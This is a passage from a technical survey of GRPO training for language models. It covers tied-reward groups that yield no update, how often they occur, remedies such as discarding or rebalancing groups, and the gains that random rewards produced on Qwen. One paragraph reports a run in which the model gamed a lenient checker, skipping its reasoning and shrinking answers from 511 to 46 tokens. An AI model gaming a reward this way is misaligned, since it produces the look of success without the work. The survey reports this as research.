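Without an offset of that kind, a group of answers with equal rewards has no effect on the reward part of a GRPO update.

### From equal rewards to no update

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula for the advantage gives 0/0, which the software has to turn into zero. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the usual small constant to the denominator. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead sets every advantage to zero by rule.

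*PowerAtlas* (2026), a paper on language models that schedule electricity and computing loads, contains a short proof of what happens next. With an advantage of zero, the clipped objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho \cdot 0,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon) \cdot 0\big) = 0$$

for any probability ratio $\rho$. An expression that equals zero whatever the parameters are has a gradient of zero. This still holds on the second and later steps from the same batch, when the ratio has moved away from one, so clipping can't turn a tie into an update.

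When every answer in a group gets the same reward, each reward minus the group average is zero, so leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes no difference. Leaving each answer out of its own baseline doesn't help either, because the remaining rewards have the same average.

For rewards of 1 and 0, a tie is the end point of a more general rule. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the reward part of the first update from a batch is

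$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the correct answers and $\bar{s}_-$ is its average over the wrong ones. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single correct answer and 0 for none. The last drop is abrupt. A lone correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the multiplier on the update is still two-thirds of its maximum. If that answer had been wrong as well, there would have been no update at all.

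### The chance of a tie

Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy answers a prompt correctly. If the answers in a group are independent draws, they are all correct with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{tie}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table gives this chance in percent. Its last column uses the group size from *DeepSeekMath*.

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 4$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
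|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.8 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 32.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | under 0.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 65.6 | 43.0 | 18.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81.5 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 52.6 |

A model's average accuracy on a dataset is a poor predictor of how many groups will tie. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0.99 and half have 0.01, the average accuracy is 50 percent, but about 92 percent of groups of eight answers will tie.

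The expected variance of the rewards within a group is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}$$

The variance of a single reward is $p(1-p)$. The extra factor appears because GRPO measures deviations from the group's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled rewards than $p$ does. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where Groups Split* against reading this average as a steady signal. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.05, a group of eight has an expected variance of 0.042, but two-thirds of such groups have a variance of exactly zero, and the remaining third average about 0.12. Most groups therefore produce no update, and the occasional group that does produces a large one.

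The tie formula assumes that the answers in a group are sampled independently. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) instead draws them jointly so that they cover more of the policy's distribution, and reports fewer ties throughout training. The formula also assumes that the reward has only two values. Finer scores make exact ties rarer, but when scores are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation can greatly magnify the small differences between them.

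### Too easy, too hard or too similar

All eight advantages are zero whether the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong. The mean raw reward distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 when all are correct and 0 when all are wrong, but it doesn't show why the answers score the same. The prompt may be so easy that the model nearly always solves it, or so hard that it almost never does. Or the policy may have narrowed until it gives almost the same answer every time.

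The three-answer example shows the effect of narrowing. With C as the correct answer and a starting probability of 0.1 on C, 43 percent of groups of eight tie. If training moves the policy to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, 92 percent of them do. The prompt hasn't changed. (Low entropy and ties can also feed each other.)

Sampling a few hundred answers to a prompt shows whether its success rate is really close to 0 or 1, whereas a sample of eight can easily be misleading. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed prompts with difficulty labels through five GRPO runs of 120 steps. The 156 prompts labeled "unlearnable" produced ties in 68.2 percent of their appearances. In the remaining appearances, almost a third, the group contained both right and wrong answers, so the model had some chance of solving those problems. A success rate of about 5 percent on every one of the 156 prompts would produce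 the same share of ties.

Sampling more doesn't reveal near-copies, because a narrow policy can be wrong in the same way 500 times in a row. Detecting them requires comparing the answers. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to turn each answer into a vector, then measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Eight wrong solutions that paraphrase one another suggest a narrow policy, whereas unrelated ones suggest a hard problem. *ExTra* also tracks the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which is already available from the rollouts. But low entropy alone is ambiguous. Across 600 partial solutions to hard problems, lower entropy went with a slightly better chance of reaching the right answer (a correlation of −0.23).

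Raising the sampling temperature tests whether a tie persists when the answers vary more. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, on three models they had trained with DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of training prompts for which every sampled answer was correct, which was zero for all three models before training.

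| Model after training | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.1 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.8 | 62.1 | 34.8 |

More than half of the largest model's perfect groups were no longer perfect at a temperature of 1.2. The model solved those prompts less reliably than the training rewards suggested. But raising the temperature itself causes mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the original answers were near-copies.

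When every answer in a group is wrong, easier questions can reveal progress. *SCOPE-RL* broke each of 755 problems into four sub-questions and tested Qwen3-8B-Instruct with and without them. The model solved more of the main problems when the prompt included the sub-questions, and the more sub-questions it answered correctly in sequence, the more often it solved the main problem. A checker that looks only at the final answer would give 0 both to a solution that fails at the first step and to one that fails at the last. A group can also fail for a reason unrelated to the problem. In an example from *PowerAtlas*, a model hasn't learned the required output format, so every answer gets the same formatting penalty.

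### What still moves the weights

When the reward part of the loss contributes nothing, the parameters can still change.

A KL penalty in the objective still pulls the policy toward the reference model. The pull is zero when the policy matches the reference model, so the penalty can only reverse drift from some other source. If the trainer instead subtracts the penalty from the reward, the penalty enters the comparison between answers, as *ARES* (2025) explains, and can break the tie. With eight correct answers, for example, dividing by the standard deviation then turns slight differences in the penalty into full-sized advantages, and training favours the answers closest to the reference model.

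An entropy bonus, which some trainers add to keep the policy varied, also works without any difference in reward. It flattens the policy on solved and unsolved prompts alike. Some methods put entropy inside the advantage instead, and *MGE-PO* (2026) works out an odd consequence. Take a batch in which every answer is wrong and complete. Each answer $i$ receives a penalty of $-\gamma(1-u_i)$, where $u_i$ is an entropy-based quantity. Subtracting the batch average leaves

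$$\tilde{A}_i = \gamma\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

so an answer with an above-average $u_i$ ends up with a positive advantage. Training then makes a wrong answer more likely, even though the method never gave it a direct bonus.

The optimizer, the algorithm that converts gradients into parameter changes, can keep moving the parameters after the gradients become zero because it also uses past gradients. Ellison and colleagues use AdamW, which moves each parameter by a running average of its gradients, divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. Their settings multiply these averages by 0.9 and 0.95, respectively, at each step before adding the new gradient's contribution. If all the gradients suddenly became zero, each step would be $0.9/\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 0.92, times as long as the one before. The tenth step would still have 45 percent of the original length, and the parameters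 would move a total distance of about twelve full steps. All of this movement would come from earlier gradients and none from the tied prompts.

AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter toward zero. With Ellison and colleagues' learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and decay of 0.01, each step shrinks the parameters by one part in 100 million, so 10,000 steps would shrink them by only 0.01 percent.

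When all the answers to a prompt score the same, other prompts usually have the most influence on how the model's answers to it change. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update from a group with mixed scores can change the answers to a tied prompt. In Ellison and colleagues' maths run with Qwen3-1.7B, each batch had 64 prompts and 46 percent of the groups had mixed scores, so about 29 prompts supplied the reward gradient that changed the model's behaviour on all 64.

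In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external software and found that most solved prompts stayed solved despite such indirect updates. If every answer to a prompt was correct in one pass through the data, the prompt produced no reward gradient of its own, but the chance that all its answers would be correct again in the next pass was above 80 percent for single-turn tasks and above 90 percent for multi-turn tasks during most of training.

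Tied groups can also change the size of the update from the mixed groups. If half the groups in a batch tie and the loss averages over every group, the average reward gradient is half what it would be over the mixed groups alone. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes leaving tied groups out of the average for this reason. AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely cancels a constant halving but not changes in the share of ties from one batch to the next.

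### Training only on tied problems

The most direct test comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The researchers sampled 512 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and selected 190 MATH problems, some of which the model solved on all 512 attempts and the rest on none. They then trained the model on this set with GRPO and compared the run with ordinary training on MATH. Their standard setup uses groups of eight answers and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

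The large number of samples made the ties reliable. After 512 identical results, the chance of the other outcome is very probably below 0.6 percent, so a group of eight would contain both outcomes less than 5 percent of the time.

When all the answers to a problem scored the same, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. But training starts at the reference model, where the gradient of the KL term is zero. The researchers conclude that such problems mostly hold the policy in place and don't improve its abilities. One of their measures, the average advantage, is weak evidence by itself because the advantages in any group add up to zero, tied or not, unless the average gives more weight to longer answers. They also tracked the KL divergence and the model's accuracy.

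This test pooled solved and unsolved problems, but another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly what happens when the model keeps failing. The researchers trained the model on a single problem at a time, including ten problems that it had failed in all eight attempts. Before training, it scored 64.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. For three of the ten hard problems, the average reward was 0.00 at both the start and the end of training, and those runs finished at 63.6, 64.0 and 62.8 percent on the test. On the other seven, the model eventually earned the reward, and its final test scores ranged from 48.0 to 71.4 percent.

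In this small sample of three runs, constant failure left the model almost unchanged, whereas a rare success sometimes did a lot of damage. In one harmful run, the checker rewarded a final answer to a geometry problem with no working. The model learned to skip its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46. This happened because training had rewarded a guess, although someone who saw only the short answers might think the model had given up after too much failure.

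Larger training sets gave similar results. The researchers trained on every MATH problem that a model had failed in all eight attempts, and average scores over five benchmarks changed little. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 30.9 to 31.9 percent and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 36.1 to 35.5 percent. Training on the full set raised them to 37.6 and 46.7 percent.

### How common ties are and what they cost

In recent runs, about half of all groups tie, meaning every answer in the group gets the same score. Yu and colleagues found ties in 58.8 percent of 16,882 training steps in a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. The share rose from 53.6 percent early in the run to 61.0 percent in the middle and 61.8 percent late. Ellison and colleagues measured 54 percent on maths and 63 percent on logic puzzles for Qwen3-1.7B, and 47 and 57 percent for the larger Qwen3-4B. Bay and Yearick calculated 44 percent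 for groups of eight from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. Ties were most common in the tool-calling runs by Liu, Qian and colleagues, where only about 20 percent of prompts produced a reward gradient.

The total share of tied groups can stay fairly steady while the kind of tie changes completely. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) describes this pattern in training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Early on, groups tie because all the answers are poor, and later because they are all good. *AAPO* (2025) also reports that zero advantages become much more frequent late in training, whatever the group size. Logging all-correct and all-wrong groups separately helps show which kind of tie is occurring. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends recording the total share of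 ties from the first step, because other training statistics can look healthy after learning has stopped.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with more all-wrong groups performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that tied scores cause poor performance, since a worse model will fail more problems anyway.

The most obvious problem with tied groups is wasted text. Yu and colleagues counted more than 46 million tokens in tied groups during a single run. Unless the software skips them, tied groups may also take up time in the policy update, which can use more computation than generating the text. In the tool-calling runs, the update took three to five times as much computation as generating the rollouts. *QuasiMoTTo* points out that having fewer useful groups per batch also makes the gradient noisier.

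Larger groups reduce ties but take more compute to generate. At Shopee, sampling more answers per prompt cut the tie rate by 17 percent. Bay and Yearick calculated that getting 95 percent of the expected gradient of an unlimited group takes 11 answers for a prompt with a 50 percent success rate and 69 for a prompt with a 5 percent success rate. Ellison and colleagues instead discarded tied groups and drew replacements, which required generating 1.48 times as many groups per update.

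### Neither praise nor punishment

When all the answers to a problem score the same, the reward makes none of them more or less likely, whether they are all right or all wrong. Suppose seven of eight answers are long derivations, the eighth is a one-line guess, and all of them are wrong. Each scores 0, so the reward favours neither the derivations nor the guess. A length penalty would break the tie by giving the guess a higher score.

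## What trainers do with groups that carry no signal

A tied group takes as much compute to generate as a useful one. Trainers can discard it, change the task so that the answers score differently, score the answers on something other than correctness, or compare them with a baseline from outside the group. It is easy to get non-zero advantages from a tied group, but much harder to get advantages that reflect which answers are better.

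### Discarding tied groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced dynamic sampling. The trainer samples 16 answers per prompt and drops every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. It keeps drawing new prompts until it has 512 mixed groups, then updates the model.

The DAPO team added its changes to GRPO one at a time. The last, dynamic sampling, raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 percent. This was the largest gain from any of the changes, but the experiment doesn't show what dynamic sampling would achieve without the others. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports no gain in accuracy from dynamic sampling. However, the filter it describes can remove the correct answers to a prompt and keep the wrong ones, whereas DAPO keeps or drops whole groups.

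The model still has to generate every answer in a group before the trainer can discard the group, which *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) says takes a lot of computation. The DAPO paper argues that the filter need not slow training much, because the few longest answers take up most of the generation time. The DAPO model reached the same score sooner with the filter than without it.

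Prompts that the model nearly always or almost never solves largely drop out of training, because their groups are the most likely to have identical rewards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this concentrates training on a narrow range of medium-difficulty prompts.

Plain GRPO has the same bias, since its reward gradient comes from the same mixed groups. The filter only refills the batch with more prompts that produce mixed groups. It doesn't help the model learn from hard prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong, and there can be many of these. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a GRPO run with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and groups of 16, nearly 45 percent of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35 percent still were at the end. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but enlarges the advantage of the rare correct answers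 to hard prompts, which helps only once the model has produced a correct answer.

Predictive skipping avoids generating groups that are likely to tie. Yu and colleagues describe a method called GRESO that uses a prompt's past rewards to predict whether its next group will tie, and skips the prompt if so. The method in *Prompt replay* (2026) instead keeps a buffer of prompts that recently produced mixed groups and reuses them, generating fresh answers each time.

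A predictor can also throw out groups that would have been useful. The risk looks small for solved prompts, because most of them stayed solved in the tool-calling runs. Unsolved prompts are less predictable. Even "unlearnable" prompts sometimes produced mixed groups, and a rule that permanently dropped prompts after a few ties would have lost those groups.

### Mixing in easier problems

The path-finding study by Prakash and Buvanesh is the clearest test of what to do when every answer is wrong. The prompt lists the connections of a star-shaped graph, and the model has to give the path from the centre to the end of a specified branch. The study tested four training algorithms, and all of them left the success rate at zero on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each.

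The simplest method was Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning did no better, and it broke down under its large penalties.

The other two try to score individual steps. VinePPO has the model finish its answer several times from the point before a step and several times from the point after it. The step's advantage is the change in the success rate:

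$$A_{\text{step}} = V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

If every continuation fails, this difference is zero minus zero, so the method produces the same tie as a single final reward, even though its feedback looks much denser.

Rewarding Progress uses the same formula but lets a different model, the prover, write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers, one that could solve about 65 percent of the hard graphs and one that could solve about 85 percent. About half of the step advantages were non-zero with the weaker prover, and about 60 percent with the stronger one. The model in training still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model, so steps that helped a prover didn't help the model.

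All four algorithms learned the task on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20 percent, so none of them was broken.

Plain Dr. GRPO worked on the hard graphs when half of the training set consisted of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. At first only the easier graphs produced updates, but these updates also changed the model's answers to the hard prompts until some were correct. Most of the improvement on the hard graphs was transfer from the easier ones, since a model trained only on the five-by-five graphs solved about 65 percent of the ten-by-ten ones, compared with about 85 percent for a model trained on both.

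Two other kinds of easy graph failed. When the easy graphs had two branches of five nodes each, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer, which doesn't work on graphs with ten branches. When they had five branches of two nodes each, the model could look up the answer directly in the list of connections, so it never learned to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved all of the easy half and none of the hard half.

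It would have been hard to predict which easy graphs would help, but an equal mixture of all four kinds also worked, and the training reward reached 1.0. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty instead of searching for the right one. Their evidence comes from one artificial task and one small model, and the method requires some version of the task that the model can already solve occasionally.

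### Putting help in the prompt

A trainer who has no easier version of a problem can add help to the prompt. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, or ZPPO (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026), does this for small models, using a larger model as a teacher. When the student gets fewer than half its attempts at a question right, ZPPO can build two new prompts from the question. The first shows a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong answer from the student, in random order, and states only that exactly one is correct. The second lists the student's wrong answers and labels them all wrong.

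The student then writes a group of answers to each new prompt, and the checker scores them as usual. The teacher's help makes it more likely that some answers are right, which gives GRPO differences in reward to learn from. The teacher's words appear only in the prompt, so training never directly makes the student more likely to produce them. Difficult questions also go into a buffer and are reused until the student gets at least half its attempts right or newer questions replace them.

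Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models on questions about images, using a 27-billion-parameter teacher, and tested them without any help in the prompt. The table gives average scores on 16 image benchmarks and 10 text benchmarks. Every trained model in the table used the buffer. In the distillation runs, the student learned to imitate the teacher's word probabilities on answers it had written itself.

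| Training | 0.8B, images | 0.8B, text | 2B, images | 2B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 25.2 | 56.8 | 45.3 |
| Distillation | 42.3 | 23.2 | 58.0 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 45.5 | 28.7 | 59.2 | 47.4 |
| ZPPO | 50.3 | 33.1 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

The gains are smaller for larger student models. The method also rewrites questions that the student sometimes solves, so tied groups account for only part of the gains.

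*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains the student directly on correct teacher solutions whenever all of the student's own answers are wrong. The paper points out that this is equivalent to giving every token of the teacher's solution the same advantage of +1.

Rewording the prompt can also break ties in reward. *P^2O* (2026) froze a model partway through training and gave it 1,980 hard problems with and without optimised prompt templates. The templates restored differences in reward on problems that had lacked them. The average variance over all the hard problems stayed at about 0.249, so the templates shifted variation to those problems without increasing the total.

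### Writing wrong answers for solved problems

A problem that the model always solves gives no signal because its group contains no wrong answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 4,300 MATH problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts, and replaced two of the eight answers in each group with solutions the model had written under instructions to get the problem wrong. GRPO's formula then gives each of the six correct answers an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

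This raised Qwen3-4B's average score over eight benchmarks from 35.8 to 41.2, while ordinary GRPO on the same problems raised it to 38.7. GRPO could still learn from this set because not every group tied. For example, a problem the model solves 95 percent of the time has a two-in-three chance of passing the selection, and a third of its later groups will contain a mistake. The method also helped when only 40 percent of the training problems came from the solved set, raising the average from 38.0 to 39.8.

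The quality of the wrong answers mattered more than their presence. Yang and colleagues also tried changing only the final answer of a correct solution. This creates the same difference in reward, but the 4B model's average dropped to 33.4, below where it had started. The penalty applied to the sound reasoning as well as to the wrong final answer. Giving the model the start of a solution and steering it toward a chosen wrong answer did less harm, with an average of 37.3, but was still worse than ordinary GRPO.

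### Scoring answers by entropy or confidence

Other methods keep the same prompts and answers but score a different property. RL-ZVP, named after zero-variance prompts, gives each token in a tied group an advantage based on the entropy at its position. When all the answers are correct, it gives larger positive advantages to tokens chosen where the entropy was higher.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, object that entropy can be high either because a model has several good continuations to choose from or because it can't identify a good one. They also point out that some existing methods reward uncertain tokens in correct answers, while others reward confident ones.

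LENS, the method from Feng and colleagues, uses the probability of the whole answer instead. A correct answer keeps its reward of 1, and a wrong answer $y$ gets

$$\tilde{r}(y) = -\frac{\pi(y)}{D - \pi(y)}$$

where $D$ is one divided by the number of correct answers. The more confident the mistake, the larger the penalty.

In the three-answer example, only C is correct, so $D$ is 1. The wrong answer A has probability 0.6 and gets a reward of −1.5, while B, also wrong, has probability 0.3 and gets −0.43. Suppose a group contains five As and three Bs. Feng and colleagues normalise the new rewards within the group, which gives each A an advantage of −0.77 and each B an advantage of +1.29. Training therefore makes B more likely, even though it is wrong. One update with a step size of 1, averaged over the group, changes the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.39, 0.51, 0.10).

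The correct answer gains almost nothing directly, but the rule stops one wrong answer from dominating, which could give the model a better chance of finding something new on a real problem with many possible answers. Feng and colleagues report that LENS beat GRPO on MATH with both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B at every number of attempts they tested, and that the gains were concentrated in the hardest problems, where all-wrong groups are most common.

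Neither entropy nor confidence indicates which tokens were right, and a wrong answer can contain many right tokens. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge individual reasoning steps in answers to 500 MATH problems, without telling it whether the final answer was correct. It judged 51.5 percent of the steps in the wrong answers to be sound.

Xu and colleagues' own method, contrastive policy optimization or CPO, brings in information about correctness. It computes the probability of each token twice, once normally and once after showing the model the reference answer $y^*$, and takes the log of the ratio:

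$$\delta_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y^*, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that token. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the model sees the reference gets a $\delta$ of +0.92, and one that falls from 0.4 to 0.1 gets −1.39. In a tied group, the advantage is $\delta$ times a constant, so some tokens in a wrong answer can be reinforced while others are penalised.

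In a test of whether this signal tracks correctness, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished its answers 16 times from selected tokens. Accuracy was 57 percent from tokens on which the two probabilities agreed, and about 48 percent from tokens that the reference had made at least ten times less likely. It was no higher from tokens that the reference had made more likely. The signal seems better at finding bad tokens than good ones.

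Xu and colleagues compared several methods in the same training setup. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 62.5 | 68.5 |
| DAPO, which discards tied groups | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| RL-ZVP | 60.7 | 70.4 |
| CPO | 70.2 | 77.0 |

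RL-ZVP helped one model and hurt the other, and did worse than DAPO on both. DAPO also changes GRPO's clipping and the way it averages over tokens, so the filter may not explain all of its lead. CPO's lead is large, but it adjusts the advantages in every group, tied or not. In a comparison that isolated its effect on tied prompts, CPO beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 points on average. CPO also benefits from showing the model the reference answer during training, which the entropy methods don't do.

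### A baseline from outside the group

Eight wrong answers all equal their own average, but they fall short of an average taken over other prompts. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, sort prompts into clusters by meaning and keep a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. The baseline $b$ and the scale $s$ then blend this history with the current group:

$$b = w\,\mu_{\text{hist}} + (1-w)\,\mu_{\text{group}}$$
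$$s = \sqrt{w\,v_{\text{hist}} + (1-w)\,\sigma_{\text{group}}^2}$$

The advantage is $(r - b)/s$, and the weight $w$ grows as the historical average becomes more reliable.

Suppose the model fails a prompt in all eight attempts, its average reward on similar prompts is 0.3, and this history has a weight of one half. The historical variance is 0.21, so the baseline is 0.15 and the scale is 0.32. Each of the eight wrong answers gets an advantage of −0.46. If all eight had been correct, the baseline would have been 0.65 and each answer's advantage would have been +1.08.

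A shared advantage again punishes or rewards all eight answers equally. It doesn't rank them, but it can still move the policy in a useful direction. If the eight answers are five As and three Bs, all wrong, the average change in the logits is −0.01 for A, −0.03 for B and +0.05 for C, the correct answer. C gains because it was missing from the sample.

But GRPO loses little by ignoring this. If it leaves out the division by the standard deviation, its expected update for groups of eight is seven-eighths of the true gradient. Tied groups contribute nothing to that update, but the mixed groups make up for them. An outside baseline can recover at most the remaining eighth on a prompt that the model sometimes solves. On a prompt that the model can't solve, the expected gradient is zero and the shared penalty only adds drift. If the model has never solved a similar prompt either, the historical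 mean is also zero, so the advantages stay at zero.

Yet BV-Blend averaged 51.7 on six maths tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 45.5 for GRPO. The historical scale also changes how the method weights different prompts, which may explain more of the gain than the signal recovered from tied groups does. With a fixed weight of one half, as in the example, the average fell to 43.7.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COPO*, use the current batch's average as the outside baseline. They warn that giving every answer to a prompt the same advantage can reward poor answers more than they deserve, so they give the outside baseline most of the weight only when the final answers agree. Eight identical wrong answers get nearly the full shared penalty, whereas eight different wrong answers get much less. This mostly limits punishment to confident mistakes, where it is least likely to strengthen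 an answer that already dominates. All-correct groups always agree on the final answer, so they get nearly the full shared praise.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of only giving every answer in an all-correct group the same positive advantage. They did this by adding imaginary rewards of zero to the group, which lowers its mean reward. Two added zeros give each real answer an advantage of +0.47. The 4B model's average fell to 32.9, about three points below the untrained model, and all five versions they tried on this model did worse than ordinary GRPO. With eight added zeros, it scored 3.7 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 27.4 percent for GRPO and 13.1 percent before training. The smaller 1.7B model improved slightly, so the method isn't always harmful.

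### Comparing the repairs

The same study comes closest to a fair comparison, although it covers only problems that the model could already solve. The table shows average scores over the eight benchmarks.

| Training on solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Irrelevant text added to the prompt | 28.1 | 39.3 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
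| Wrong answers written by the model | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Extra score from a reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Extra score for varied answers | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Shared praise, two added zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Shared praise, three added zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Differences of about a point mean little here, but the pattern fits the other experiments. Of these repairs, only using the model's own wrong answers and adding a reward model's score beat GRPO on both models. Both methods provide a basis for preferring one answer over another. Rewarding variety itself also breaks ties, but it lowered the average on both models.

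No comparison of this breadth exists for problems that the model never solves. There the best evidence is still the star-graph study.

Trainers can also combine methods. *Each Prompt Matters*, a paper from Shopee, considered discarding answers too wasteful for its very large model. It first removed problems that smaller models consistently solved, then sampled more answers per prompt and added penalties for length and repetition. About 5 percent of groups still had tied rewards, and it used RL-ZVP only for those.

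## Rewards assigned at random

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward as 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, regardless of the answer's content. In 2025, a widely used maths model gained 21 points on a standard test from training with such rewards. The gain was surprising because the expected gradient is zero, as with any uninformative reward, so the model would be expected to stay roughly the same. Researchers still disagree about why it improved.

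### Updates of ordinary size

Coin flips rarely produce a tied group. All 16 coins in a group land the same way about once in 32,768 groups, and in every other group GRPO computes advantages as usual. Chen and colleagues worked out their average size for a group of $G$ answers:

$$\mathbb{E}|\hat{A}| = \frac{2}{G\,2^G} \sum_{K=1}^{G-1} \binom{G}{K} \sqrt{K(G-K)}$$

For groups of 16, the spread of the advantages is about 0.97. A perfect checker produces the same spread on a problem that the model solves half the time, so the size of the advantages doesn't show whether the reward distinguishes between actions.

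How far the parameters move depends on whether successive updates agree. If 2,400 updates of equal length all point the same way, the parameters end up 2,400 lengths from where they started. If each update points in an independent random direction, they typically end up about $\sqrt{2400}$, or 49, lengths away. A weak bias can therefore eventually outweigh much stronger noise, provided the bias keeps pointing the same way.

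### The gains on Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 64 prompts per step. The untrained model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500. Training with rewards from a correct checker added 29.1 points, and training with rewards decided by a fair coin flip added 21.4.

Random rewards also worked when the odds were uneven, even when each answer had only a one in a thousand chance of a reward. At that rate, only 1.6 percent of groups contain any reward, or about one group per step. In a group with one rewarded answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen −0.26 each. When the chance of a reward was zero, all answers received the same reward and the model didn't change.

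The result didn't carry over to the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 model families, which mostly stayed flat or got worse under random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study, training with the correct checker clearly worked best. The weaker and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, the model did this in 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. About 61 percent of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28 percent of those without it. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 percent. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score by about ten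 points, roughly half the gain.

Training has nothing comparable to strengthen in a model without this habit. The Llama models wrote little or no code. One OLMo model wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but only 21 percent of those answers were right, compared with 40 percent of its answers without code.

The researchers also induced the habit without training, by forcing every answer to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent but cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. So most of Qwen's gain from random rewards was available without changing its parameters.

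### How clipping turns noise into a push

This doesn't explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping. They made eight updates on each batch of answers, so clipping could affect every update except the first.

If a token had a probability of 0.02 when the model wrote the batch and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the clipping limits are 0.016 and 0.024. At the first update the probability is still 0.02, and positive and negative advantages push it up and down equally hard on average. If the first few updates happen to move it to 0.025, which is above the upper limit, clipping removes the push from every answer with a positive advantage. The pushes from negative advantages remain, so the average push is downward. If the updates instead move the probability to 0.015, clipping removes the downward pushes, and the average push is upward.

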